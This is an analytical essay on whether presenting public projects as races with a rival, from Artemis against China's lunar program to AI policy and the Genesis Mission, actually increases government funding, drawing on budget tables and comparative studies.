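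In January 2004, a year after the loss of the shuttle Columbia, President George W. Bush told NASA to retire the shuttle and land astronauts on the Moon by 2020. Most of the money for this program, called Constellation, was to come from other parts of NASA's budget. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, warned in 2007 that China would probably reach the Moon before the Americans returned. China had flown only two crews by then and had announced no plan for a crewed landing, and the warning brought in little money. NASA's share of federal spending fell from 0.66 percent in 2004 to 0.55 percent in 2010. An expert panel found in 2009 that Constellation needed about $3 billion more a year, and President Obama proposed cancelling it.

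Congress gave up the lunar goal but kept much of the hardware. A 2010 law required NASA to continue developing a crew capsule, now called Orion, and to build a large new rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS), using existing contracts and shuttle parts where practicable. NASA worked on both for seven years without an approved plan to land anyone on the Moon.

### How China became the rival

President Trump ordered a return to the Moon in December 2017, in a directive that referred to commercial and international partners but not to China. The administration began to speak of a race in March 2019, soon after a Chinese probe made the first landing on the Moon's far side. Vice President Pence announced that the United States was in a space race "just as we were in the 1960s" and gave NASA five years to land a crew.

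Democrats also took up the theme. Bill Nelson, President Biden's NASA administrator, showed House appropriators a picture from a Chinese Mars rover in May 2021 while asking them for money. China's space agency publicly committed to a crewed Moon landing before 2030 only in May 2023, four years after Pence's speech. Chinese engineers were already working toward one, so the Americans had not invented the contest, but they had declared a race before China announced a target date.

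By 2026, US officials routinely described the return to the Moon as a race with China. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said in July that the gap between the two countries' landing dates was "months, not years" (IANS, *US in renewed Moon race with China, timeline now measured in months*, 2026). Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House science committee, also argued for urgency in *China is racing to the moon, and America must clear the path* (2026). Even NASA's auditors wrote, in the introduction to their *Semiannual Report* (NASA OIG, 2026), that a "second space race" was accelerating.

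### What Congress paid

The figures below are for the annual budgets that Congress approved.

| Fiscal year | NASA budget ($ billions) | In 2025 dollars | Share of federal spending | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 19.7 | 25.6 | 0.47% | Last budget before Trump's directive |
| 2019 | 21.5 | 26.8 | 0.48% | Pence declares a space race |
| 2020 | 22.6 | 27.6 | 0.35% | First budget after his speech |
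| 2023 | 25.4 | 27.2 | 0.41% | China announces its landing goal |
| 2025 | 24.9 | 24.9 | 0.35% | White House proposes a 24 percent cut for 2026 |
| 2026 | 24.4 | 24.4 | 0.33% | Congress rejects most of that cut |

NASA's budget rose by 5 percent in the year after Pence's speech, compared with the 89 percent increase Kennedy approved in 1961. After inflation, NASA's 2026 budget is about 5 percent smaller than it was before the White House began to speak of a race. NASA's share of federal spending overstates the decline, because emergency pandemic spending raised the federal total from 2020, but throughout this period the share stayed well below a quarter of its 4.4 percent peak during Apollo.

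The table omits almost $10 billion that Congress gave NASA in a July 2025 tax and spending law, nearly all of it for human spaceflight. Isaacman may have been referring partly to this money when he spoke in July 2026 of a "historic investment" in Artemis. If NASA spent it over five years, its annual budget would rise by about 8 percent.

The White House wanted a much smaller NASA. It requested $18.8 billion for fiscal 2026 and, in April 2026, the same amount for 2027. The Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee proposed $24.9 billion for 2027 (Smith, 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*).

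| | Total ($ billions) | Science ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted for 2026 | 24.4 | 7.3 |
| White House request for 2027 | 18.8 | 3.9 |
| House committee, May 2026 | 24.4 | 6.0 |
| Senate subcommittee, November 2026 | 24.9 | 7.4 |

The proposed 2027 budget would have cut NASA's science funding by 47 percent and raised funding for human exploration, which includes Artemis, by nearly 10 percent. Science receives about 30 percent of NASA's money but would have supplied about 60 percent of the net saving. The White House had made a similar choice a year earlier, when it listed returning to the Moon before China did among its reasons for cutting lower-priority research. So the race gave Artemis priority over other parts of NASA, but the administration did not treat it as a reason to give the agency more money.

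Congress has supported science more than a Moon race would require. The House committee held NASA's total budget steady but cut science by $1.3 billion, which left more for everything else. The Senate subcommittee restored science funding in full. It also supported a troubled mission to bring rock samples back from Mars, but told NASA to run it "as a proving ground for human exploration". A science project evidently had a better chance of support if it could share the priority given to human spaceflight.

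In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, Republicans on the committee said their bill would position the country "to win the race against China to the Moon". They proposed a 1.8 percent increase for NASA, which would return its funding to the level of 2024 and 2025. None of these figures is final. A temporary funding measure expires on 11 December, and McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, notes that the two chambers still disagree over science funding.

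### Where the two programs stand

Artemis II lifted off on 1 April 2026 and carried a crew around the Moon for the first time since 1972. The White House proposed its second round of cuts at almost the same time (Brown, 2026, *In 2026 NASA flew astronauts around the Moon for the first time*). NASA estimates that the mission reached an audience of more than 570 million, but this success did not persuade the administration to ask for a larger budget.

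The landing has slipped repeatedly from Pence's 2024 deadline. An executive order in December 2025 directed NASA to prioritize landing a crew in 2028, according to Scientific American. Two months later the agency rearranged its missions. Artemis III had been the landing flight, but according to The Space Review, neither of the commercial landers, SpaceX's Starship and Blue Origin's Blue Moon, had any chance of being ready for a crew in 2027. The mission will now stay in Earth orbit, where astronauts will practice docking with one or both landers. Chandra (2026), in *Artemis Rewritten*, adds that NASA settled on the early version of SLS and adopted a permanent lunar base as a long-term goal.

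The official schedule in Creech's *NASA's Human Landing System* puts Artemis III in 2027, the first landing on Artemis IV in early 2028 and a second landing late that year, which leaves little room for trouble. Isaacman told employees in September that Artemis III was about three months behind and that a summer 2027 launch was the "best-case scenario", according to Sauers's *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028* (2026). NASA reaffirmed the summer date a month later, but it will not choose a lander for Artemis IV until testing favors one, as CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* reports. Both companies still have to land on the Moon without a crew, and SpaceX also has to show that it can move large amounts of very cold propellant between ships in orbit.

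China has chosen a simpler mission. One Long March-10 rocket will send the Lanyue lander toward the Moon, and another will send three astronauts in the Mengzhou capsule. The two craft will dock in lunar orbit, and two astronauts will descend to the surface. The program's chief designer, Wang Xiang, said the plan suits the technology and launch sites China already has, according to Xinhua's *China unveils detailed plan for manned moon landing* (2026). In February 2026 engineers flew the rocket to a low altitude and tested the capsule's escape system. A related rocket, the Long March-10B, reached orbit in July (Fan and Li 2026, *China aims for manned moon landing before 2030*).

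China's complete lunar rocket has not yet flown. A leaked slide described by Wall (2026), in *China lays out plans to land astronauts on the moon 'before 2030'*, schedules the first flight of Mengzhou on the smaller Long March-10A for 2027, an uncrewed landing for 2028, a full rehearsal for 2029 and the crewed landing before the end of 2030. That could be a year later than the usual official target of "before 2030". On current schedules, the Americans are one to two years ahead. But their landing date has slipped by four years since 2019, while China's has not changed since 2023, although its hardest tests are still to come.

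The Chinese government's commitment to the program is difficult to measure because it publishes no budget comparable with NASA's, but its public language differs from that of the United States. When China's space agency briefed reporters in November, Xinhua's *China steadily advances lunar exploration endeavors* (2026) described steady progress toward set goals and did not mention the United States. Chinese leaders may privately see a race, as Kennedy did, but they evidently do not need to announce one each year to keep the work going.

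### Why the language and the money diverge

Rivalry may protect a program from cancellation without enlarging it. Artemis is the only one of the three plans to outlast the president who proposed it, and the only one with an active rival. Biden kept it in 2021, although he could have canceled it as Obama had canceled Constellation. But SLS and Orion survived Constellation's cancellation in 2010 without a race, much as the space station survived in 1993 after losing its Soviet rival. Congress has also twice resisted deep cuts to science missions, most of which are unrelated to a race to the Moon. NASA programs often seem to survive without a rival, so China's part in protecting Artemis could be small.

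Another possibility is that prestige moves governments less than danger does. Apollo seems to count against this view because it was pursued for prestige, but its backers thought that prestige would sway other countries' loyalties in a contest between two nuclear powers. Few officials now expect a Chinese landing to change any alliance. The United States has also landed astronauts on the Moon six times already, so winning a race to return is worth less than winning the first race.

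Military spending on space supports the distinction between prestige and danger. Congress created the Space Force in 2019, largely because of Chinese and Russian weapons that could disable American satellites. Its budget grew from about $15 billion in fiscal 2021 to about $29 billion in 2024, while NASA's grew by only 7 percent. Some of the Space Force's increase came from programs it took over from other services, and military contractors also have supporters in Congress. Still, China was the rival in both cases, and most of the added money went to the agency that could point to a danger.

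The argument that Congress's main aim was regional jobs rests on what it funded. For fiscal 2021, with Pence's deadline three years off, NASA requested about $3.3 billion for lunar landers and Congress provided $850 million. Congress gave SLS roughly $2.6 billion, more than NASA had requested. If Congress had mainly wanted to beat China, it would not have underfunded the landers, which any landing requires. The law of July 2025 followed the same pattern. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate committee that oversees NASA, presented its space money as a way to win the race with China. It included $4.1 billion for SLS, $2.6 billion for Gateway (a planned station in lunar orbit) and $1 billion for buildings at NASA centers in five southern states, but nothing for the landers.

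Contractors do not always win, however. The changes of early 2026 sidelined Gateway, months after Congress had funded it, and ended work on a larger upper stage for SLS. NASA's inspector general found that contracts for cancelled Artemis hardware had reached $5.9 billion (Dinner 2026, *NASA's canceled Artemis hardware contracts reached $5.9 billion, audit finds*). Isaacman justified this firmness by pointing to China. In remarks that Cowing (2026) printed as *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*, he promised not to "accommodate the lobby of suppliers" and rejected the idea that more time and money would make a landing more achievable. He recalled the "extraordinary national resources" behind Apollo, but what he wanted to revive was its pace. Talk of a race had become an argument for managing NASA differently on much the same budget. SLS and Orion, the largest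 of the old contracts, remain in the plan.

Jobs therefore explain NASA's steady total budget and its choice of hardware better than rivalry with China does, but the rivalry better explains why the White House spared exploration from its cuts and set a 2028 date for the return to the Moon. The comparison with the Space Force suggests why rivalry has not produced a budget like Apollo's, though the lack of a recent shock like Gagarin's flight could explain that equally well.

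Better evidence may come soon. *Artemis 3 has been pushed to late 2027* reports that the White House requested $2.8 billion for the landers in 2027. If Congress trims that sum while adding to SLS, it will further strengthen the case that jobs explain the spending. If members without NASA work in their districts vote for more NASA funding after each Chinese success, rivalry is having an effect of its own. A Chinese landing ahead of the Americans would be the shock that has been missing so far, and if NASA's budget did not rise afterward, that would be strong evidence against prestige as a source of money.

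An American landing in 2028 would test whether Artemis depends on fear of losing to China. NASA intends to have SpaceX deliver a pressurized rover to the Moon no earlier than fiscal 2032, and Blue Origin a habitat no earlier than 2033. If the program depends on that fear, Congress would probably cut these missions once astronauts have returned to the Moon.

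## What studies across many programs and countries find

Most of the projects described so far are famous, which makes them a poor sample for judging whether threat helps a project succeed. Suppose governments begin twenty crash programs against a rival and four of them work. If only those four become well known, people who later study crash programs will conclude that they usually succeed. Calculating the real success rate requires counting the failures, and judging the effect of threat also requires looking at projects that had no rival. Nobody has a complete list of either, and governments sometimes hide failures, as the Soviet Union did with its Moon rocket.

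### Three projects that people tend to forget

The US Air Force began studying a nuclear-powered bomber in 1946. Because a reactor uses so little fuel, the plane could have stayed in the air for days, ready to strike the Soviet Union and safe from an attack on its base. Like the Manhattan Project, the program paid for competing designs. General Electric worked on an engine that heated air directly in the reactor, while Pratt & Whitney tried to carry the heat to the engine in a liquid. In the mid-1950s, a converted bomber powered by ordinary engines flew 47 times with a small reactor aboard to test the shielding.

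The main difficulty was weight. The crew needed heavy shielding from the reactor, but the added weight required a more powerful reactor, which needed more shielding. In December 1958 the magazine *Aviation Week* reported that the Soviets were already flying a nuclear-powered bomber. The story was wrong, but it gave the program's supporters a new argument. President Kennedy cancelled the program in March 1961, after fifteen years and about $1 billion, because a useful aircraft still seemed remote. Two months later he proposed the Moon landing. The Soviet Union was the rival in both cases, but engineers could explain how they would reach the Moon, while long-range missiles had already taken over much of the bomber's purpose.

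Governments funded the Human Genome Project without an enemy to compete against. It began in 1990, with the American government as its largest funder and laboratories in several other countries taking part. In 2003, two years early, it finished sequencing nearly all of the human DNA that the methods of the time could read. It cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, less than planned. A few early American supporters had warned about Japanese biotechnology, and in 1998 a private company, Celera, announced that it would sequence the genome first, which made the public laboratories hurry. But by then governments had been paying for the project for eight years. Its success is weak evidence that governments will pay for something like Apollo without a rival, because after inflation it cost less than a twentieth as much.

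In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut their output, and within months the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. France had little oil of its own and depended on imported oil for about two-thirds of its energy. In March 1974 Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced that the country would start 13 large nuclear reactors within two years, and the government went ahead without a vote in parliament. By about 1990, nuclear plants were producing three-quarters of the country's electricity. The plan was a series of similar projects rather than a single one, but together the reactors cost about as much as Apollo, in a much smaller economy.

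The danger came from abroad, but France was not competing with the oil producers. The plan also depended on earlier work by the state electricity company, EDF, which already wanted more reactors and had settled on an American design that it knew would work. Italy relied on imported oil at least as heavily, announced a large nuclear program of its own in 1975, and built almost none of it. The oil shock therefore prompted France to act in 1974, but France completed its program largely because of its institutions. When oil prices collapsed in the mid-1980s, France had more generating capacity than it needed. It slowed new orders but completed most of the reactors already under construction.

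These projects fill in some of the combinations that a list of famous successes omits.

| | Reached its technical goal | Did not reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat or rivalry with another state | Atomic bomb, Apollo | Nuclear-powered bomber, Soviet Moon landing |
| No rival state | Human Genome Project, French nuclear plan | Human Brain Project |

A few examples cannot show how often projects succeed or fail with and without an external threat. A fuller count could still understate any benefit of threat, because frightened governments attempt projects they would otherwise reject as too risky. Those projects may fail more often even if the pressure improves each one's chances. A fair comparison has to account for how hard the projects were.

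### Three American weapons programs

Dall'Agnol (2024), in *Defence Economics and Innovation*, tries to do this for three American weapons programs. The B-2 is a stealth bomber that the Air Force developed in the 1980s. Future Combat Systems was the Army's plan, from around 2000, to replace heavy armor with lighter vehicles, drones and sensors on a single network. The F-35 is a fighter that the Air Force, Navy and Marines share.

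Dall'Agnol judges each program by its cost, schedule, performance, usefulness to the government and record in operation. He gives more weight to usefulness and operations than to cost and schedule, so a program can be years late and still count as a success. He then rates three possible causes as low, medium or high over the program's life.

- **Threat** depends mainly on the American share of the world's material capabilities, such as population, industry and military spending. The larger the share, the safer he takes the country to be.
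- **Feasibility** depends on experts' assessments and on how steady the program's budget and planned quantities were.
- **Consensus** depends on how far Congress, the armed services and the rest of the executive branch agreed on the program.

| Program | Threat | Consensus | Feasibility | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-2 | High, then low | Medium, then low | Low, then high | Closer to failure |
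| Future Combat Systems | Low | Medium, then low | Low | Failure |
| F-35 | Low, then high | Medium, then high | Medium, then high | Closer to success |

He concludes that a program needs both feasibility and consensus to succeed, and that the two are enough. Threat makes success more likely because it brings money and helps people agree, but a program can succeed without it.

The three cases do not show that threat is unnecessary. The only success had a rising threat, and both failures had a low or falling one, so the scores fit equally well with a theory that threat is necessary. The Human Genome Project is better evidence that it is not, though it was not a weapons project.

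Some of the measures also overlap. A steady budget counts as a sign that a program is feasible, but it is equally a sign that politicians agree on it. Dall'Agnol acknowledges the risk of circular reasoning and tries to avoid it by following each program over time. The measure of usefulness to the government has a similar problem. For the F-35, he defines usefulness as deterring China, Russia and other enemies, so a growing threat makes the program more successful almost by definition.

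Future Combat Systems is the most interesting of the three because its low threat score is debatable. The United States held a large share of world power in the 2000s, but it was also fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Army had designed the system mainly for large battles between national armies and aimed to send a brigade anywhere in the world within 96 hours. The system was not much help against insurgents, and the wars took priority for money. The threat was real, but a threat gives priority to projects that help meet it in time, and it can take resources from others. Germany's wartime order to drop research that would not produce results soon had the same effect.

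The B-2 bomber is better evidence about funding than about technical success. The Air Force originally wanted 132 B-2s. In January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union dissolved, President Bush announced that production would stop at 20, and the Air Force ended up with 21. The aircraft worked and has flown in several wars. It lost its priority as the threat faded, although its high price had already weakened its support in Congress.

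Congress kept funding the F-35 despite rising costs and delays. In 2010 the program's costs breached a legal limit that triggers a formal review, and the aircraft was ready for combat in 2015 instead of 2011. Dall'Agnol attributes the continued funding partly to the growing threat from China and Russia and to the lack of an alternative aircraft. But he also reports that the program had facilities and subcontractors in places represented by 90 senators and 424 members of the House. The space station survived with a similar spread of contracts after its rival had disappeared, so the F-35 might have survived without a growing threat too.

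Three programs, all American and chosen for their different results, can show how threat might affect a project but not how large the effect usually is.

### Threat and innovation across countries

Studies that compare whole countries have many more observations, but they measure innovation in general rather than individual megaprojects. The best-known theory is "creative insecurity", which the political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor set out in *The Politics of Innovation* (2016). New technology hurts some groups, such as firms with old equipment and workers with old skills, and they press the government to protect them. Taylor argues that governments overcome this resistance when they fear enemies abroad more than conflict at home, because they then want industries that can produce weapons or earn enough foreign currency to pay for essential imports.

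One chart in Taylor's 2018 slides, *Why Are Some Countries Better at Science & Technology Than Others*, compares the innovation rates of 34 countries from 1970 to 2010 with a "threat balance" that runs from 1, for mostly domestic tensions, to 5, for mostly external threats. Taylor measures innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cite often. A country scores closer to 5 if it has few strikes, low inequality, heavy imports of food and energy, a recent history of foreign conflict and no recent civil war. Taiwan, Israel and South Korea, which all face hostile neighbors, are among the fastest risers in his data.

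Taylor also finds that domestic institutions explain less than people expect. He lists 20 countries, including Italy, New Zealand and India, that have been strong democracies for at least thirty years without becoming leading innovators.

The link between threat and innovation is modest. One chart compares countries' innovation from 1975 to 1995 with their involvement in military disputes of increasing severity, from threats to war. None of the correlations is higher than 0.35, so no single level of conflict accounts for more than about an eighth of the differences in innovation between countries.

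The threat balance also combines too many things. Low inequality and few strikes might help innovation directly, even without a threat, perhaps because they go with good schools. Counting energy imports as a threat makes the theory fit countries with no obvious enemy, but it also makes almost any small industrial country look insecure. Taiwan, Israel and South Korea had American support as well as dangerous neighbors, and a threatened country without a rich ally might do much worse. Taylor himself emphasizes foreign training and contacts, and tracks how many Taiwanese and South Korean students earned American doctorates.

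Brummer's *Innovation and Threats* (2022) tested the theory with cross-country regressions. It found that threats raise national innovation, and this result held for different periods and different versions of the model. It also found that threatened states are more likely to produce advanced military technology. These findings make it less likely that Taylor's pattern comes from one odd measure, but they don't remove the problem that countries with dangerous neighbors differ from safe ones in many other ways.

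China fits the theory only in part. *Insecurity and Ambition* examines whether the country increased its innovation efforts when foreign threats outweighed domestic ones. It sometimes did, but it also spent a growing share of its economy on research when external threats were falling and the country was stable at home. As the title suggests, ambition may be a separate motive, since a government can want to lead without feeling endangered. That is also the simplest reading of Kennedy's private remarks about the Moon.

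### Two centuries of technology adoption

In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that many countries adopt new technologies faster in periods when power is spread more evenly among states. In their mathematical model, a government decides how much to support a new technology. Firms that would lose from the technology offer the government rewards for blocking it, while consumers offer rewards for allowing it. The country may then face a dispute with another state. If power is spread evenly, that state is more likely to be close to the country in strength, and better technology is more likely to decide the result. The government therefore has more reason to resist the firms, and the firms have less reason to object because they also want the country to be safe.

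To measure how evenly power is spread, they use each state's share, *s*, of the world total for six resources: population, urban population, military spending, soldiers, iron and steel, and energy use. With *n* states, the concentration of power is

C = √[(Σs² − 1/n) ÷ (1 − 1/n)]

This measure equals 0 if every state has the same share and 1 if a single state has everything. It ranged from 0.22 to 0.42 between 1816 and 2008.

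The adoption data cover twenty technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. Milner and Solstad measure how fast the use of each technology per person grew each year, and stop counting once a technology becomes outdated. Use grew by an average of 4.26 percent a year. When concentration was one standard deviation lower, it grew by 5.6 percent a year, or 31 percent faster. Over a decade, those rates produce growth of about 53 percent and about 75 percent.

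Three tests support the result. Earlier changes in the concentration of power help predict later changes in technology adoption, but changes in adoption do not help predict later changes in concentration. The result also holds when the measure of power excludes steel and energy, both of which new technology affects. It becomes about 20 percent stronger when the analysis leaves out televisions and cash machines, which would be of little use in a war.

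The main analysis has 82,567 observations, but concentration has the same value for every country in a given year. This weakens the evidence, because there are in effect fewer than 200 observations of concentration, and it changes slowly. Anything else that changed worldwide over the same decades could produce a similar pattern. When Milner and Solstad use one observation per year and control for the average level of democracy, the estimated effect of concentration falls by about a third but remains clear.

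The threats that individual countries faced mattered much less than concentration. A typical change in military spending by neighbors and great powers was associated with a rise of roughly 0.2 percentage points in the adoption rate, compared with 1.3 points for concentration. Having been at war the year before made little consistent difference.

Milner and Solstad count the Cold War as a time of weak competition because two states held so much of the world's power. Yet the hydrogen bomb, the missile build-up and Apollo all date from that period. Evidently, two governments can be willing to spend enormous sums on competing with each other even when most countries feel little pressure to adopt technologies such as tractors. Milner and Solstad also study the spread of existing technology, and they found no link between the concentration of power and when the twenty technologies were invented.

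The Swedish example comes closer to a megaproject. Parliament had refused to fund railways for more than 25 years, and attempts to build them with private capital had failed. In October 1853 the Crimean War broke out between Russia and the Ottoman Empire, and Swedish politicians became much more worried about defense. The government soon decided to build the main lines itself and put a naval engineering officer, Nils Ericson, in charge. By the early 1870s it was spending almost 15 percent of its revenue on railways.

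This resembles Logsdon's account of Apollo, since the technology already worked, the arguments were familiar, and a foreign crisis ended the delay. But it is an awkward illustration of the statistics, because concentration fell by only a third of a standard deviation between 1845 and 1853. The outbreak of war probably did more to change minds than the gradual shift in power that the study measures.

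### What wartime research left behind

The effects of a threat can also outlast it. During the war, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), directed by Vannevar Bush, paid American universities and companies to work on radar, penicillin and many other military problems. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) used records of all the inventions OSRD funded to trace the long-term effects. They found that the contracts helped create local clusters of technology firms across the country, with more new high-tech businesses and more jobs until at least the 1970s. In an earlier version of the paper, Gross and Sampat (2020) also found that American innovation as a whole shifted permanently toward the technologies OSRD had supported.

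Gross and Sampat think the clusters sustained themselves because firms and skilled workers attracted others. But wartime officials in a hurry gave contracts to places that were already good at research, and the military kept buying from many of those places during the Cold War. Some of the later growth may come from this existing strength and the Cold War purchases rather than from the wartime money.

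Even if the whole effect is real, it comes from research spending. The war explains why Congress paid, but the same spending in peacetime might have produced similar clusters. The finding also concerns a program of many contracts with many organizations. Gross and Sampat observe in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that people who want to copy the wartime effort often cite the Manhattan Project when OSRD would be the better model.

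Defense spending in general may have the opposite effect. *Crowding Out Innovation* (2026) finds that unexpected defense spending leads the government to borrow more in the short term, and that this borrowing is associated with less innovation by companies. The two results are compatible because most defense spending does not fund research, and companies that need to borrow may suffer when the government competes with them for credit. A threat that raises military budgets could therefore help the technologies the government chooses and hurt others, and a study of only the chosen ones would miss the harm.

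### Does mentioning a rival change public support?

Survey experiments could isolate the effect of rivalry better than historical evidence can. Researchers would give randomly chosen groups the same description of a project, mention a foreign competitor to only some of them, and compare each group's support for funding it. There is too little experimental evidence on technology spending and AI regulation to estimate reliably how much naming a rival changes opinion on either. Ordinary polls, such as Gallup's 1961 question about the Moon, cannot measure this effect because everyone hears the same wording.

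A good experiment would have to state the cost, because people can easily say they support beating a rival when it costs them nothing. It would also need a group that reads about an equally serious danger with no rival behind it, such as an oil shortage. Otherwise, a rise in support could be a response to danger of any kind. The experiment would have to ask about spending and regulation separately, because someone who hears that China is ahead might want more public money for AI, fewer rules for companies, both or neither.

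An experiment on legislators or their staff would be more informative than another one on voters, because even a strong effect on the public would not prove that rivalry affects budgets. Congress funded Apollo despite public opposition to the cost.

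## Race framing in AI policy and the public projects that followed

AI is a current test of how much naming a rival helps a public project. American officials have for years described AI as a race with China, and some of their advisers have asked for a state AI project. Most of these appeals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people at every kind of mental work, or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all of it. If race framing worked as it did for the Moon program in 1961, large public budgets should have followed.

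### From a Manhattan Project to a Sputnik moment

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to advise it on trade with China and national security. In November 2024 the commission made 32 recommendations, the first of which was for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The commission also recommended that the Pentagon give AI a DX rating, the top priority rating, which Apollo had held. None of the recommendations addressed the safety of AI.

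On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public one and that anyone could download. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". On 27 January Nvidia, which makes the chips behind most AI models, lost nearly $600 billion in market value, and President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

DeepSeek resembled Sputnik more in the surprise it caused than in its origins. Sputnik came from a state program, whereas DeepSeek began as a hedge fund's side project and, as War on the Rocks reports, at first avoided state money to protect its global ambitions from Beijing. The response also differed, since Congress created nothing comparable to NASA after DeepSeek. The big American investments were already under way. Microsoft had announced about $80 billion of spending on AI data centers on 3 January,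 and OpenAI and its partners had announced their $500 billion Stargate project at the White House on 21 January, six days before the market sell-off.

The Trump administration adopted the language of a race. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites the phrase as an example of how nuclear comparisons came to dominate the debate. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. The plan was mostly about removing rules, speeding up permits for data centers and selling American AI abroad. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws also cited a race with adversaries. Political priority includes exemptions as well as money, and the exemptions went mainly to private companies.

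In its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025), the commission turned to other proposals, urging Congress to adopt "Quantum First" by 2030 as a national goal. For this recommendation, it "presumes that China is actively racing" to build quantum computers that can break codes, and is probably hiding its most advanced work. The presumption may be correct, but because it includes concealment, a lack of evidence could never count against it. American officials reasoned in much the same way about Germany's bomb and about Soviet missiles in barn silos. On AI, the commission proposed tracking advanced chips and renting them to Chinese customers through the cloud instead of selling them. Another recommendation on technology competition is classified, so readers of the public list cannot tell whether the commission had given up on an AGI program.

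The commission published 30 recommendations in November 2026. In those on AI, as summarized in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), it calls for independent security reviews before anyone uses Chinese open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download and run) in critical infrastructure, national security work or systems holding sensitive personal data. It also wants chip exporters to certify that sales to China will not use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs. The summary lists no program to build AGI.

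Members of Congress also changed their account of the danger. In a joint report that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese models with Huawei's telecoms equipment. Small American carriers had bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later paid billions to remove it. The committee feared that Americans would come to depend on Chinese models, which is a different problem from China reaching superintelligence first. It recommended building an American alternative, but cheap models that companies can adapt would meet that need without a crash program.

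### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission, the government's largest public AI effort, by executive order on 24 November 2025. The Department of Energy runs it, and Darío Gil, the under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM, directs it. Wright said the mission would call on the country's best minds and industries, as the Manhattan Project and Apollo had.

The Genesis Mission's purpose is narrower than the comparison suggests. The order, quoted by AIP, describes a platform that would use the government's scientific data to "train scientific foundation models and create AI agents to test new hypotheses". A foundation model is a large, general model that researchers can adapt to many tasks, here in fields such as chemistry or fusion. The stated goal is to double the productivity of American science within a decade (Clare Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes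 Stock One Year In*, 2026). When asked in Congress how to measure this, Wright suggested the speed of drug discovery.

The first awards, totaling $320 million, went to a shared computing system called the American Science Cloud and to groups that prepare decades of laboratory data for training models, FedScoop reported. Grants for individual research teams followed in July 2026. By October the Department of Energy had 297 projects, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The twelve largest awards announced that month totaled $159 million, or about $13 million each. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a computer replica of its experimental fusion reactor. The University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold, and Fermilab will use AI to design chips that work in space and in extreme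 cold.

The term "Super Intelligence" in that announcement's title could mislead a reader, because the administration uses it for all AI. An order of September 2026 told federal agencies to use the term, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Several of the scientists' project titles still contain "AI", but the department's descriptions beneath them use "SI".

The Genesis Mission does not aim to build the most capable AI before a rival does, so it does not meet the definition of a state AI project. Gil told Nuwer (2026), in *Darío Gil*, that AI and quantum computing are the new scientific instruments, comparable to telescopes and microscopes. Companies build the most capable general models and give the program access to them, along with computing power and tokens, the units in which companies meter a model's use. The government also does not control frontier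 AI the way General Groves controlled the bomb. As Gibbons points out, the heads of a few companies decide when to release powerful models. The program would start to meet the definition if the department began training a general model meant to surpass the companies' models, but nothing in its awards so far suggests that it will.

#### Whose money it is

Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and industry $2.5 billion. The White House asked for $1.2 billion in fiscal 2027 for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, but both chambers of Congress refused. A Senate draft would allow at most $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. The department is operating at 2026 funding levels until the two chambers agree. "We are limited by funding",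 Gil said, and called Congress his highest priority.

Congress has provided little new money, so much of the $5 billion probably comes from agencies' existing budgets. The think tank IFP found that most of the money for the Energy Department's early awards came from regular appropriations, and that some of it went to work the department's Office of Science was already supporting.

This led to the dispute over whether the program diverts research money. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a physicist, accused the department of imposing a "Genesis tax" on its other research, according to AIP. Wright denied that the program takes money from the Office of Science's research, arguing that the AI tools serve every field. Gil has also rejected reports that his office is diverting funds. In *The DOE Is Going All-In on AI*, a post on a software vendor's blog, Almeida (2026) alleges that nuclear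 physicists at the national laboratories lost about a third of their 2026 program budgets to the new priority. No better source confirms a cut of that size.

Wright's answer does not really meet Foster's complaint. A new AI tool may help nuclear physics as a field even if a particular group loses its graduate students. The budget request for 2027 also supports Foster's general point. The House Science Committee put the request for all the programs under Gil at $8.38 billion, only $116 million more than in 2026. If the $1.2 billion for the AI and quantum office is part of that total, as it appears to be, most of it had to come from existing programs or from work that the office would take over. Adrian Cho, a science reporter, wrote that researchers feared this when the department reorganized in 2025. That December, the Energy Sciences Coalition (2025), a group of universities and scientific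 societies, suggested a way to avoid it by asking Congress to pay for core research first and then add up to $5 billion for Genesis and a few other initiatives.

As with Artemis, competition with China gave a favored program priority over others in the same agency without adding much to total funding. Liu (2026) notes in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that the administration presented Genesis as part of that competition while proposing significant cuts to agencies leading its AI work.

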